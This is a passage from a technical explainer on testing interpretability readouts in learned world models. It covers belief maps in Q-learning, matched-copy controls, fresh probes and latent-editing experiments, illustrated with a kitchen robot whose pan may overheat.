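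They obtain this information by keeping a second table, the belief map $H$, during training. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it records how often the agent expects to visit every other state and action. When the agent moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, both tables change by the same rule:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a^*)\big)$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(\mathbf 1_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a^*)\big)$$

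Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ discounts later events, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. The term $\mathbf 1_{s,a}$ counts one visit to the current state and action. The first rule doesn't contain $H$, so updating $H$ can't alter the agent.

If both tables start at zero, the Q-value always equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward. Both sides are zero at the start, and each update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions on both sides, so they stay equal.

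When neural networks replace tables, their random starting weights break the first step of this proof, so Yau and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds. An engineer can still compare the two sides to see how far the record has drifted. Agreement between them doesn't prove that the record is correct, though, because both sets of expectations for the pan above give a value of 0.5.

The belief map is also large, as a reviewer noted in NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2020). In a task where a cart balances a pole, Yau and colleagues use 162 states and two actions, which gives 324 Q-values and about 105,000 entries in the map. They suggest tracking a few named concepts instead, such as "overheated" in a kitchen.

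A planner like the one Maes and colleagues use doesn't need such a record, because it computes its predicted futures explicitly and anyone with the saved weights can recompute them. The argument matters more for agents such as DreamerV2, where a value head reduces the distant future to one number. If a world model keeps learning while in use, the engineer should also save the predicted latents behind each decision, because later weights won't reproduce them.

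### Measuring the distortion: a matched copy

An engineer who wants to add a jointly trained head for "overheats" to a trained world model of the kitchen should first continue training two versions from the same saved weights, one with the head and one without. Both should train for the same number of steps on the same batches, so the version without the head also sees any extra recordings of overheated pans, but not their labels. Comparing the version with the head to the original model instead could make gains from longer training look like effects of the head, as Cheung and He's control showed. If the head will be present from the start of training, both versions have to be trained from scratch.

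A third version, trained without the head and with a different random seed, shows how much two ordinary models differ. Suppose the two versions without the head choose clearly different plans from 8 of 100 starting positions. If adding the head changes the plan for 10 positions, that is very little evidence that the head matters, but 40 would be a real effect. The planner should use the same random draws in every comparison, because different draws alone can change which plan it chooses.

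### Comparing the rollouts

The engineer next gives both versions the same images and the same planned actions. Subtracting one version's latents from the other's can mislead, because joint training may have rescaled or rotated them. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) uses measures that don't depend on the scale of the latent. One of them applies 32 random actions to the same latent and computes

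$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted latents across actions}}{\text{mean squared distance from the starting latent}}$$

If the predictor ignores the actions, this ratio is zero. It was 0.67 for a model that planned well on a block-pushing task. Another measure divides the error of a ten-step rollout by the true movement per step. Repeating the first latent at every step scores about 10, while one of the repaired models scored 1.6 to 1.7. The paper treats such measures as a test of whether a model can plan at all, not as a way to rank planners.

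*Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that a model can also achieve low prediction error on recorded data by attributing outcomes to the wrong variable. The paper's test saves the full state of a simulator and runs it forward from there twice, once with the action of interest and once with a reference action. Everything else is the same, so the difference between the two futures is the effect of the action.

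For the pan, the two actions could be leaving it on the plate and lifting it. Suppose a simulator gives final temperatures of 75 °C and 63 °C, and a decoder reads these forecasts from the two versions:

| | Leave the pan | Lift the pan | Effect of lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 75 °C | 63 °C | −12 °C |
| Without the head | 70 °C | 66 °C | −4 °C |
| With the head | 75 °C | 71 °C | −4 °C |

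With a limit of 72 °C, only the version with the head correctly predicts that the pan will overheat if the robot leaves it in place. But joint training achieved this only by raising every predicted temperature. The model still underestimates how much lifting the pan helps, and its prediction for the lifted pan is now less accurate.

Tan and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they added training targets for hidden properties of objects. The probe's score for mass rose from 0.10 to 0.48, but the error in the predicted effect of a push went from 0.68 to 0.72, on a scale where predicting no effect gives an error of 1.

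### Fresh probes for both versions

The third step is to fit new probes of the same size to both versions, using the same examples. Comparing the trained head with a new probe would mix differences in the latents with differences in how the head and probe were trained.

Some of these probes should target quantities that the head never learned, such as the position of the pan, the colour of its contents, or a person's hand near the plate. Suppose joint training raises the probe's score for overheating from 0.1 to 0.9 but lowers its score for position from 0.95 to 0.60. Training the head has then displaced some of the position information that the planner needs, as in the example with two features and one number. The engineer should test encoded and predicted latents separately, because the encoder may keep a feature that the predictor loses.

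An untrained network is a useful control. Tan and colleagues gave a network force-sensor readings from a real robot as an input. A probe recovered the present force with a score of 0.91 before any training and 0.88 after training that included predicting force. After training on visual targets alone, the score fell below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. A high score may therefore mean only that an input passed straight through the network. A large drop from the untrained score suggests that training discarded the input or made it hard for the probe to recover.

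### Changing the latent

The last step tests whether the rest of the system uses what the reader reads. For a linear reader with weights $v$, the smallest change to a latent that raises the reader's weighted sum by $\Delta$ is

$$z'=z+\frac{\Delta}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

The earlier example of a feature that serves only the labels shows what the test can reveal. The predicted latent is $(f,\,0.01\,q)$, where $f$ forecasts the contents and $q$ determines the head's warning, and the planner's score is the squared distance from $(1,0)$. Plan A leaves the pan on the plate and has the latent $(1,\,0.01)$, which scores 0.0001. Plan B lifts it a little early and has the latent $(0.8,\,0)$, which scores 0.04. The planner therefore chooses A, although the head outputs "overheats" for it. If the engineer sets A's second number to zero, the head switches to "safe" and the planner still chooses A, so the warning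 had no influence on the choice.

Now suppose the model forecasts burnt contents for plan A, with $f=2$, and the reader uses $f$. Plan A scores 1, and the planner chooses B. Changing $f$ to 1 makes the reader output "safe" and lowers A's score to 0, so the planner switches to A. The reader and the planner therefore use the same part of the forecast.

These edits change the last latent, so they test only the planner's score. An engineer can test the forecast by editing a latent early in the plan and letting the predictor continue from there. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) does this with a simulated robot arm, passing each edit through the learned predictor before decoding the result into images. Decoding the edited latent immediately would mostly test the decoder.

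A test that edits a world model's internal state should check whether the predictions change in the way the edit specified, not just whether they change. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the internal state of a world model for the Atari game Breakout along probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But a larger shift in almost any direction will change a network's output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The correlation also doesn't show whether the ball moved to the place the edit specified.

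*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses a more specific test on models that generate video. It takes only clips in which a ball rolls left, pushes the model's internal state along the probe's "right" direction, and counts how often the ball then rolls right. The ball did so much more often than in a control that used the "left" direction, and more often than when a text prompt asked for rightward motion.

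*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Its world model predicts the motion of two colliding discs. Liu and Chen first confirmed that the model forecasts correctly when shown a disc with a changed velocity, since otherwise a failed edit would be hard to interpret. They then edited the latent once and let the model run for 12 steps without further input. Edits confined to four directions of the 192-dimensional latent passed their tests in two of three newly trained models, while random edits of equal size passed in none.

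Liu and Chen built these directions from differences between the latents of matched runs with and without the velocity change. This is probably safer than using the probe's weights, because it changes the latent in ways that actually occur. For the pan, the engineer could encode pairs of scenes that differ only in how hot the pan is. Liu and Chen had also trained their main models on runs with the velocity change, which may have made the edits work better than they would in an ordinary world model. Their edits to a disc's position failed the tests designed to rule out unspecific effects.

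In a follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) found that after one step only 0.8% to 13.7% of the edit's squared size remained in the original four directions, although the edit still steered the rollout. An engineer who probed only those directions could wrongly conclude that the edit no longer had an effect. The forecast pan temperature over the whole rollout is a better measure of that effect.

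An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has a specific effect, because an edit along a single direction can fail even when the model uses the quantity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to change the direction of motion represented in V-JEPA 2. After edits along one to five probe directions, the motion direction read by a separately trained probe was still more than 50 degrees from the target, but with about 20 probe directions the error fell to 12 degrees. The engineer can fit a probe, fit another at right angles to it, and continue until new probes can no longer recover the quantity, then edit all these directions together.

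*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) offers a template for testing whether the planner uses the decoded information. It edits an agent's internal state along the decoded direction and checks whether the chosen action changes as the task's rules predict, compared with a random edit of equal size. In the kitchen, editing the present latent from "warm" to "almost too hot" should make the planner lift the pan earlier. If it does so from 70 of 100 starting positions, but from only 6 with random edits, the planner is clearly using this information. If the reader's output changes every time but the plan changes in only 6 cases, editing along the reader's direction affects the choice no more than a random edit does.

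The engineer should record changes in the forecast and the plan separately, because a planner that scores only the last latent may ignore a pan that overheats halfway through and then cools. If the edit makes the rollout show burnt contents at that point but the plan stays the same, the reader may be reporting the forecast correctly while the fault lies in the planner's objective.
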